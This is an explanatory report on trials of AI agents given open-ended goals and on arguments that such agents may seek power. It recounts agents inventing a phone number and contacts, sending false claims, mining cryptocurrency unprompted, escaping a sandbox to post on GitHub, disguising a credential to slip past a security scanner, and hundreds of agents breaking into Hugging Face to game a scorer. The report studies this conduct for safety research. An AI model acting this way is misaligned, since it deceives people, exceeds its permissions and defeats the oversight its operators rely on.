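Agents have done better when the goal had a definite end. Kapoor and colleagues set up the CRUX project to run open-world evaluations regularly. In the first, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called OpenClaw. It wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, completed Apple's forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later.

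Building and submitting the app cost $25, but the whole trial cost about $1,000 because the agent kept checking whether Apple had decided. Partway through, without being told to, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. At $35 an hour, ten days of checking would have cost $8,400.

People stepped in five times. Four interventions dealt with Apple's rules or a crash in the harness, and only one with a mistake by the agent, which had forgotten where to find its login details. According to the logs, the agent also gave Apple a made-up phone number instead of asking for a real one. Apple approved the app without objection, even though its sound switch did nothing. The trial therefore didn't test how the agent would have responded to a rejection.

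In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. After two weeks and about $20,000, the compiler passed 99% of a demanding set of tests written for GCC, a long-established compiler, and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. But the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all its optimisations switched off. When the compiler's code reached about 100,000 lines, fixing one fault tended to break something else.

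The software company Cursor used hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents to build a web browser. They wrote more than a million lines of code in a week, at an estimated cost of $10,000 to $50,000. When all the agents had equal standing, only two or three did useful work, so Cursor reorganised them into a hierarchy. The browser displayed simple websites but was far from ready for public use.

In the essay version of their paper, Kapoor and colleagues note that users complained that the compiler could not handle a beginner's first program without extra set-up and that the browser froze on its welcome page. They think people disagreed about both projects partly because the developers had not said what they were measuring. The projects are strong evidence that agents can work productively for a week or more on a well-specified task, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software for everyday use.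 Most of what outsiders know about the projects comes from the companies that ran them, whose products benefit from the publicity.

### Shops run by Claude

In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office, with profit as a clear measure of success. Claude chose the stock, set prices and answered customers. The first version lost nearly all of its revenue through poor planning, false beliefs and excessive discounts. A second phase used newer models in several locations and made a weekly profit, according to Anthropic, but reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* still talked the agent into giving everything away.

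The reporters were trying to make it fail, which most customers would not do. But many people affected by a water plan would also have reasons to mislead an agent. For example, a farmer might under-report pumping to stay below a cap. An agent that handled honest reports well could still fail badly when given false ones.

Andon Labs has since given a Claude-based agent, Luna, a shop in San Francisco on a three-year lease. Luna's job is to make a profit, and it hires the staff, designs the brand and selects the products. This is much closer to a broad goal than running an office shop, because the agent decides what kind of business to run.

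### Research questions with no fixed answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two finished but unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers knew the questions well enough to judge the agents' results in detail. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from the data a model learned from.

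Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for experiments. The team stepped in to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Both agents completed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. Before the trials, nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

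The original researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, weak experiments. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tried a handful of ways to detect changed data and, when they failed, concluded that no method of that kind would work. An agent would make the same mistake if it failed to find leaks with two kinds of sensor in one district and then reported that sensors cannot find leaks.

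The agents also had AI reviewers, and their own reviewer did not accept a draft in any of about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the faults that the human experts later considered most serious, but listed them among minor ones. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than trying a new approach. They gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer, and finished with more than half of their model budgets unspent.

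However, the team found no evidence that the research agents had misrepresented data or experiments. These agents dropped attractive claims when the results contradicted them, unlike the agents that promoted the poverty screener. The research agents used newer models and worked under different conditions, so the comparison can't show why they were more honest.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, but both papers also broke an objective rule by exceeding the conference's page limit. The team repeated one trial with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness, and saw nearly all the same failures.

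### A poverty plan in under five hours

People can also use AI to write a plan while keeping control of the work. Brookings' *Vibe teaming to end extreme poverty globally* (2025) describes how three people produced a strategy at the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation. They discussed the problem for 90 minutes while ChatGPT recorded and organised their ideas, then used an AI model to turn the result into an article. The three spent under five hours in total, which they guessed was at least ten times faster than usual.

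The plan would cost $300 to $400 billion over five years. About 40% would go to cash payments for poor people, and the rest to rural investment, public jobs, small business grants and help in fragile states. The authors checked the article's facts, references and style. They did not compare the plan with one written without AI, measure the time saved or consult any of the people the plan was meant to help. They acknowledge that consulting more people would be the next step.

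Some of the arithmetic also needs checking again. The article cites an estimate by the charity GiveDirectly that lifting everyone above the extreme poverty line of $2.15 a day would cost about $100 billion over ten years. That is about four cents a day for each of 700 million people, which looks far too little even though money goes further in poor countries. The article also equates the $100 billion with 0.1% of global income, which is roughly right for a single year. If the estimate is really $100 billion a year, five years of payments would cost $500 billion, more than the entire plan. The error could have come from the model or from a person, and it remained after a review for accuracy.

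The article also helps explain why the Village's screener was a poor choice. According to the article, most people still in extreme poverty live where governments provide little help, so a website that finds existing benefits is least useful to them.

### What the successful cases had in common

The table sorts the cases by how clear the test was, what the agents could reach and how much they depended on other people.

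| Case | Clarity of test | Access to the world | Dependence on others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | High, existing test programs | Closed environment | Low | Worked, with serious limits |
| Browser | Medium, pages display or do not | Not needed for the core work | Low | Displayed simple sites |
| iPhone app | High, Apple's approval | Apple, email and code accounts | Apple's reviewers | Published |
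| Claude's shops | High, profit | Money, stock and customers | High | Losses, then weekly profit |
| Research papers | Low, expert judgement | Web and rented computers | Low | Both rejected |
| Park clean-up | Fairly high | Web | High, willing volunteers | Clean-ups took place |
| Global poverty | None given | Web and email | High, strangers | No known users |
| Brookings plan | None given | People published the text | High, if anyone adopts it | Untested |

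Agents did best on software with a clear test, but the table can't show which of these conditions mattered most, because they usually occur together. The research papers suggest that a clear test matters even when few people are involved. The app and the park suggest that agents can still succeed when they depend on people, if those people already have a reason to respond. Apple reviews every app that developers submit, and the volunteers wanted a clean park, but the charities had not asked for a benefits screener.

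More access also let the agents do more harm. If the poverty agents had been unable to send email, they would have achieved about as much and misled nobody outside the project.

The sub-tasks in the Jordan plan would fall in different rows of the table. Ranking districts by water loss resembles the compiler if the meter readings are good, since a program can check much of the work. Choosing a measure of scarcity is closer to the research papers. Persuading farmers to accept a cap would be harder than anything in the table, because they would have to give something up. An agent that chose its own sub-tasks might well build a website about saving water, because it can finish that part.

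### How far to trust single trials

Each trial was run only once, so luck could explain much of the difference between them. An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time could still succeed on its only attempt, and one that succeeds 95% of the time could fail. The app shows that an agent can get through Apple's process, and the false claims about Heifer show that an agent can make such claims, but neither result shows how often this would happen.

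A further problem is that AI Village keeps only one copy of each model, with one continuing memory. Tekofsky gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which recorded repeated faults in websites and came to assume that its next wrong click was another website fault. A fresh copy might not have done so. The agents also affect one another, so the poverty result is one observation of a group, not eight observations of separate agents. In 2025, for example, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and the other agents lost more than eight hours because they believed it was real. In a few trials of single agents on Village goals, one agent usually did about as well as the whole group.

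The harness also made some jobs unnecessarily hard. Village agents in 2025 mostly worked by clicking on screens, which the models did badly. An agent with a direct email tool and working GitHub credentials could probably have corrected the two missing spaces in a minute. But better tools would not have given the charities a reason to want the screener, and agents with a working email tool could have sent the false claims to more people.

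The age of the models is a stronger objection. Tekofsky found that agents from late 2025 stayed on task longer and tended to be more truthful than those from earlier that year, though they often became less effective once they had done the most obvious work. Today's agents would probably publish a screener much faster, but it is less clear that they would choose a better sub-task, given the first-aid guide of June 2026 and the failures of judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found in newer models. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their trials with more papers and with models including Claude Opus 5.

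Nobody has yet done the same for a goal like reducing poverty. A useful trial would run ten separate groups of current agents with fresh memories and count the people who received money or a benefit they would otherwise have missed. If all ten groups failed, the true success rate would probably be below about 26%, since a higher rate would produce ten failures less than 5% of the time.

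## Why a goal that needs many resources may be dangerous

The agents in these trials had little money and controlled nothing that people depend on for water or electricity. An agent helping to run a national water plan could have access to much more. Calling such a goal "resource-intensive" can mean at least three things, each with different dangers.

### Three meanings of "resource-intensive"

One meaning is that the plan consumes a lot, as the National Water Carrier would. If a modern desalination plant needs about 3.5 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per cubic metre, a typical figure, the carrier's yearly total is

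300 million m³ × 3.5 kWh/m³ = 1.05 billion kWh

or about 1 terawatt-hour (TWh). Pumping comes on top of this. Amman is roughly 900 metres above sea level, and lifting a cubic metre of water that far takes about 2.5 kWh even with perfect pumps, which adds another 0.7 TWh. That electricity and the money to pay for it have other uses, so the plan could harm people even if everyone involved behaved well. But engineers can estimate the amounts in advance and a government can refuse to pay. An agent that recommended the project would not need to control any of the electricity.

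"Needs many resources" can also mean that the agent itself consumes a lot, mainly in computing and fees, as the agents that wrote the C compiler did. This can waste money, but the people paying can see the spending and stop it.

The third meaning is that the agent's chance of success keeps rising as it controls more resources. Anyone can start calculating digits of pi on a cheap computer, for example, but more computers always produce more digits. A desalination plant costs far more but has a fixed size, so extra resources eventually stop being useful. The price of a plan is therefore a poor guide to whether its goal gives an agent a reason to seek control.

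### The argument about instrumental goals

An instrumental goal, such as getting money, computing power or access, is one pursued because it helps achieve another goal. Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, resist changes to their goals and acquire resources unless their designers prevented it. He was responding to the idea that a system with a harmless goal will be harmless.

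Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) but disliked the word "drives" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that most people have an instrumental reason to file a tax return, but nobody would call that a drive. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. If so, developers can't rely on a very intelligent agent to replace a badly chosen goal with a better one.

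For resources, the argument needs four premises:

1. The agent pursues its goal over a long period.
2. More resources raise its chance of success.
3. Nothing in the goal limits what the agent should take.
4. The agent can get the resources at a cost lower than the benefit.

If all four conditions are true, the agent has a reason to acquire more resources, but it may not recognise that reason or act on it.

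The first premise matters because resources take time to become useful. An agent that has to reduce scarcity until 2040 benefits from a pumping station that opens in five years, but one that will stop tonight does not. Likewise, if an agent expects to do useful work in 2031, being switched off in 2030 would make success less likely.

The second premise is plausible for a water plan only up to a point, because more water adds little once taps run all day and the aquifers have recovered. Bostrom argues that an agent could still use a surplus for protection, such as a reserve against drought, and that even a small benefit is worth having if it takes little enough effort to get.

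The third premise depends on what else the agent takes into account. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with states, which often seek power without trying to destroy every rival, perhaps because they attach some value to people elsewhere. An agent that gave even modest weight to farmers' incomes would have a reason not to take all their water, though it might still leave them too little.

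The fourth premise is the weakest for today's agents. Bostrom was mainly discussing a hypothetical superintelligence with no serious rivals, which could send self-copying probes into space and collect resources with almost no effort. He acknowledges that acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for agents that have no easy way to do it or that face competitors of similar power. The agents in the poverty trial could not even post on Reddit. An agent with the login to a ministry's payment system could acquire resources more easily, but it would still be very far from the superintelligence Bostrom described.

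### Three wordings of the water goal

The wording of the goal affects the first three premises. The fourth depends on the agent's abilities and access.

| | "End water scarcity in Jordan" | "Bring Jordan's water stress figure below 75% by 2035" | "Draft options for the ministry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | No end | Until 2035 | Days or weeks |
| Do more resources help? | Nearly always | Until the figure is safely below 75% | Slightly |
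| Limit in the goal | None | On the target, but not on the methods | A finished document |

The goal "end water scarcity" fits the argument best. Droughts and population growth could always bring scarcity back, so the agent would never finish, and more money, electricity and influence over farmers would nearly always help.

The second wording has a number and a date, but it doesn't limit what the agent may do to meet them. Since the water stress figure counts withdrawals, an agent could lower it by cutting off farms or households. If it could influence the official statistics, it could also lower the figure without reducing water use, by arguing for a smaller estimate of how much water ecosystems need.

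A fixed target may not remove the reason to gather resources either. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring equipment to check that there really are 32. Suppose the water agent is 99% sure that it has met its target, and each new survey halves its remaining doubt. The doubt falls from 1% to 0.5%, then to 0.25%, but never reaches zero. An agent whose only goal was certainty, and for which surveys had no downside, would never stop surveying.

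Even a small penalty for each survey changes this. If the agent counted each survey as a loss of 0.1 percentage points of certainty, it would do three and skip the fourth, which would add only about 0.06 points. The paperclip example is therefore a warning about goals that don't penalize further action, rather than evidence that every limited goal leads to unlimited acquisition.

The goal "Draft options for the ministry" gives the agent the least reason to seek resources. The agent might benefit from more computing time or confidential data, but control of a pumping station would not improve the document. If the agent takes success to mean that the ministry adopts its options, however, influence over officials would be useful, so even this goal needs a clear statement of what counts as finished.

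### Harm from things the goal leaves out

An agent can do serious harm without seeking power. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an example in which governments ask a future AI system to reverse the acidification of the oceans. Knowing that careless instructions are dangerous, they require that the by-products be non-toxic and that no fish be harmed. The system finds a catalyst that quickly reverses the acidification, but the reaction also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate.

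The governments had considered side effects, but not that one. Wells writes in an Inverse article that Russell fears AI might follow commands too well, rather than disobey them. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell argues that the usual approach to AI will become increasingly unworkable because it is so hard to specify objectives completely and correctly.

A similar mistake with water could be much less dramatic. Suppose an agent has to find the site on the Red Sea where a desalination plant would produce water at the lowest cost per cubic metre. At one site, the water would cost $1.00 and the salty waste would drift out to deep water. At the other, it would cost $0.99 and the waste would kill a coral reef. If the goal includes only cost, the agent will probably choose the second site, even though most people would gladly pay the extra cent.

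Both versions depend on the agent searching well. A weak agent might pick the better site by luck, or copy a design that already protects reefs. A strong optimiser finds the cheapest option more reliably, even when it is cheap because the harm falls on someone else. Russell's catalyst goes far beyond what current systems can do, so the story illustrates how an instruction can fail but can't be used to estimate how likely such a failure is.

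### What Turner and colleagues proved

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a mathematical version of Omohundro and Bostrom's verbal argument. Their proof applies to Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a value, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the most reward possible.

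The tree below is a small example:

```
Start
|-- Shut down                       (Off)
|-- Keep running
      |-- Build a desalination plant   (A)
      |-- Repair the pipes             (B)
      |-- Cap pumping from wells       (C)
```

Suppose the agent stays forever in the end state it reaches, and only its long-run average reward matters. The best choice is then to shut down if Off has the highest reward, and to keep running if A, B or C does.

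Suppose a reward function gives Off 10 points, A 6, B 3 and C 1. Swapping the reward of Off with that of A, B or C produces a new function under which the agent should keep running. There are 24 ways to assign these four rewards to the four end states. Shutting down is best in six of them, and running is best in the other 18. This difference comes entirely from running leading to three end states and shutting down to only one, so the argument doesn't need to assume that the agent fears being switched off.

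Turner and colleagues also defined power as the ability to achieve many different goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most total reward the agent can earn starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2. "Keep running" has a power of 3/4, because the agent can choose the best of three end states, and the highest of three such numbers is 3/4 on average.

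The theorem shows that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping a range of options open is optimal for most reward functions. Many environments where someone can shut down the agent have these symmetries. Like the first premise of the verbal argument, the result depends on the agent looking ahead. If γ is 0, only the reward in the next state affects the agent's choice, and when rewards are independent and drawn from the same distribution, neither branch is more likely to be best.

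Several assumptions limit how far this result applies to a real water agent. The model has a finite number of states, and its agent acts perfectly. "Most" refers to a count of possible reward functions, but developers do not choose rewards at random. A company could deliberately reward an agent for finishing a draft and stopping, which corresponds to one of the six cases in which Off is best. Keeping options open can also be harmless or even wise, for example when it means waiting for better river measurements before deciding on a dam. Turner and colleagues do not say when power-seeking by AI might become plausible in practice.

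*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) later relaxed the assumption of perfect action, extending the result to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing some setting can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. Turner writes in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that the theory applies to trained systems "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". Finding out whether language models do this requires experiments.

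### Having resources and trying to get them

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks people who make this argument often confuse what is useful to have with what is rational to pursue. His example in *Instrumental Divergence* is becoming a billionaire. Being one would help with many of his goals, but trying to become one would take more time than the money is worth to him, with a high risk of failure.

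The same could be true of a water agent. Suppose its plan has a 60% chance of success, which would rise to 80% if it controlled the ministry's budget. An attempt to take control of the budget works half the time, and if it fails, officials switch the agent off and the plan fails too. The attempt would therefore cut the plan's chance of success to 0.5 × 80% = 40%, so the agent does better by accepting the budget it has. The attempt would improve the plan's chances only if it were more than 75% likely to work.

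This supports Gallow's distinction but also shows why the danger could grow with ability. If an agent had a 90% chance of taking control, trying to do so would raise its overall chance of success to 72%. Gallow warns against assuming that acquiring resources has smaller drawbacks for a more intelligent agent, because what counts as a drawback depends on what the agent wants. In this example, though, the only drawback is a lower chance of success, so greater skill does reduce it.

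Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. In any single decision between two actions, those desires are as likely to favour one as the other. This result offers limited reassurance, because resources are useful mainly for later decisions. For sequences of decisions, Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues that the agent would tend to prefer actions that allow more choices later. He also finds that it would tend to leave less to chance and, in many cases, to preserve its desires.

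But having more choices is different from being safe or powerful. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. An agent that prefers actions that may lead to more choices would lean towards playing. Gallow concludes that these tendencies at best weakly support the idea that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic.

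Random desires are also a poor model of an agent that a ministry has told to reduce water scarcity. Gallow's result concerns an agent whose goal is completely unknown, but people know roughly what the ministry wants and can see that money and access would help the agent achieve it. This makes some dangers easier to predict.

Other philosophers question different steps. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If it means raising the probability of success, the account must also specify what that probability is compared with. Buying a well might promote the water goal compared with doing nothing, but not compared with mending a pipe for the same money. Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does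 not require an agent to preserve its goals. This conflicts with Gallow's view that preserving desires is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

### Do language models maximise anything?

These arguments all concern agents that choose effective means to a stable goal. A language model is first trained to predict text, so it may respond to "Reduce water scarcity" mainly by imitating what a consultant would write. It could produce a long plan without tending to acquire whatever would make the plan succeed.

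*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes language models before reinforcement learning as "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". A dynamical system moves from one state to the next, and only a tiny fraction of possible systems act as if they were steadily improving a fixed score. Developers have to train a model to behave like an optimiser, which takes considerable effort.

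This is a reason to doubt that a model will become a maximiser by default, but it could still happen. Reinforcement learning rewards models for reaching a result, and a harness can keep returning an agent to the same goal. An agent that imitates people could also imitate ambitious ones. If its training data describes successful managers who fight for bigger budgets, it might do the same without calculating that more money raises its chance of success.

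Hägele and colleagues tested whether models' failures look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ. Incoherence here means variance divided by total error. For example, suppose the right figure for a group of wells is 100 million cubic metres, and an agent's estimates average 110 million with a standard deviation of 20 million. The bias contributes 10² = 100 to the total error and the variance contributes 20² = 400, so incoherence is 400/500, or 80%.

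The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although average accuracy was similar. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

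Hägele and colleagues also trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got bigger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The models learned the goal sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

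For water, this makes an agent seem more likely to close the wrong valve for no consistent reason than to work patiently to gain control of Jordan's pumping stations. Such accidents can still be severe if the agent has a lot of access. Averaging several answers reduces variance, but an agent can't do this with actions that are hard to undo, such as emptying a reservoir.

The measure has an important gap, because comparing an agent's actions could make it look incoherent even if it pursues the same instrumental goal in every run. For example, an agent might always seek extra money, but ask a donor for it in one run, sell data in another and overcharge a utility in a third. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* makes the broader complaint that the technical definition of incoherence differs from the word's ordinary meaning. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper*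 argues that the experiments do not settle the conclusion, because their results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that it combines several kinds of failure that need different remedies.

Hägele and colleagues also say they believe their tasks had well-specified objectives, a limit that matters for broad goals. When the objective is wrong, they expect that error to dominate as models improve. For example, a very capable agent that lowered the water stress figure by cutting off water to farms would be coherently pursuing a bad objective.

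### Laboratory tests

Researchers can also test how models respond to situations in which an instrumental goal would be useful. InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that He and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with 76 text tasks in six groups: evading shutdown, hacking computers, running copies of the model, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned with human wishes, and deception. None of the groups is specifically about acquiring money, energy or land.

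Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used it to follow one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks results such as answers to maths problems. If rewarding success makes instrumental goals more likely, they should increase during this last stage.

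At each stage, GPT-4o scored how strongly each of the model's responses expressed instrumental reasoning. The table gives the share of responses that scored at least 0.5 out of 1.

| Point in training | Instrumental responses | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% | 15.8% to 35.5% |
| After paired answers | 38.2% | 27.6% to 48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2% to 57.9% |
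| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2% to 31.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3% to 19.7% |

Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, and the final model scored well below the starting point. The final model gave no instrumental response on 13 tasks where the model trained only on example answers had given one, while the reverse happened on three tasks. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2% of the time. In a preliminary test of a larger, 32-billion-parameter version, the rate of instrumental responses also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%. Menacing or benign wording in the tasks did not explain the fall.

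The exact rates depend on which model judges the responses. At the peak, a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched GPT-4o's verdict on only 42 of 76 responses (55.3%), so its own rate could be anywhere from 1% to 91%. For the final model, the two judges' verdicts matched on 88.2% of responses, so the second judge's rate could be at most 24%. The low final rate is therefore much better supported than the peak.

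The settings were artificial because the model only wrote text, had no tools and could not gain anything by seeking power. Each response could be at most 1,024 tokens long. If later versions reasoned for longer before answering, this limit may have cut off some responses before the part a judge would have marked. Alparslan and colleagues also note that a positive score shows what a response expressed and does not establish that the model holds a corresponding goal.

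The training rewarded correct answers to short problems, which gives a model little reason to gather resources. Training an agent to make a profit for a year, or to reduce water stress in a simulated country, might have a different effect. The results are good evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning always makes a model express more instrumental goals, but they provide little evidence about how an agent would behave with money and a decade to spend it.

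Researchers could test this more closely by giving agents a simulated Jordan with a fixed budget and chances to get more money, data or control than the plan requires. They could run each of the three wordings of the water goal many times, vary how easy the extra resources were to get, and record what the agents requested or took. If agents took more under "End water scarcity" than under "Draft options", and still more when the risk of being caught fell, their behavior would fit the instrumental argument. If they mostly ignored useful resources or collected useless ones at random, their behavior would better fit incoherent failure.

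## Cases in which agents went beyond their task

Some agents have already taken access or computing power that nobody gave them. The AI Village agents that sent false endorsements had permission to use their email accounts, but in the cases below, agents got past technical barriers, and some broke into other organisations' computers.

An agent might go beyond its task because it is collecting resources, keeps trying when it should stop, or misunderstands what it is allowed to do. The test's designers may also have given it a task it could not complete honestly. Several of these explanations can apply to the same case.

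### Mining cryptocurrency during training

ROME is a language model trained to work as an agent, mainly on software tasks. During reinforcement learning, it ran code on servers in Alibaba's cloud. The cloud's firewall issued alerts that the training servers were probing internal networks and sending traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money.

During training, an AI agent started mining cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. No prompt had asked for either, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). When alerts flagged the network traffic, the team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. But the alerts kept coming back at times that matched training episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started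 the steps that led to the traffic. The mining took computing power away from training and raised the team's costs. The researchers responded with tighter restrictions and changes to the training.

Of these cases, this one is the closest to resource-seeking, and the team described the behaviour as an instrumental side effect of training. But no task required the mining, and money would have helped only if the agent had a way to spend it. The model may instead have imitated what intruders often do with servers, which its training data could have described.

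Sceptics have suggested that an outsider planted instructions for the agent, or that an employee was mining and the agent got the blame. The match between the alerts and the agent's logs makes both explanations less likely. Still, the evidence is one team's account of its own logs, and neither the team nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios' request for comment.

### A result posted in public

In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. One of the model's test tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the workplace messaging service Slack, but under the contest's instructions, entrants submit their results on the public site GitHub.

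According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the agent then found a better training method, spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet), and posted the method on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Several later records cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7. Similarly, if an agent published a ministry's confidential draft tariff, the ministry could delete the page, but farmers who had seen it would still know the prices.

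The agent may have misread its scope because its instructions conflicted. However, one instruction included the word "only", and the sandbox was another sign that it should not post outside. OpenAI puts more weight on persistence. Earlier models gave up on the GitHub submission when they could not get out of the sandbox, so they may have stayed within the limit more from a lack of persistence than from respect for it.

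Another incident is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. An agent tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a security scanner blocked its first attempt. The agent then disguised a login credential and told the user it was doing so to get around the scanner.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, which its models had been bad at, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged all the missed ones to be low severity. In one of those, the agent tried to stop every process it could on its machine, but the command timed out. The same command would be much more serious on a computer that controls pumps.

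### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the same day it linked other agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent had to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret code. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

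The agents had instructions to use only the specified weakness, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in a shared service that supplied software packages. Other agents found the request and replied. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

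Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several chances to stop the break-in. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using the package service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. After agents overloaded the service on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems.

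*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without using the specified weakness. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would read their logs and fail them for cheating. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

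The evidence on motive includes an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each could have several motives:

| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

AI agents made these classifications, and the investigators did not have time to check them in detail.

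The agents also wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their logs. OpenAI's version did not, so they could have passed by submitting the codes on the first day, and breaking into another company gained them nothing on the test.

A faulty set-up clearly contributed to the cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When a task was impossible and agents had no acceptable way to give up, they could pass only by cheating.

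Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their scope, so it can't be excused as a misunderstanding. One justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026), but such caution doesn't show that an agent believed it had permission to be there.

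A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get access). But no agent tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered it.

The search for credentials that might be useful later fits the argument about instrumental goals. But some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own results because the information would help others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents learned to work together. It also found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during one of the model's training runs, and that the training then reinforced them.

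Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, describes such "swarms" more mundanely, as ordinary programs running the basic agent loop. This description is a useful caution against treating 700 agents as a single mind, and OpenAI notes that they often got in one another's way. The break-in is still just as serious, because a water agent would run on the same loop.

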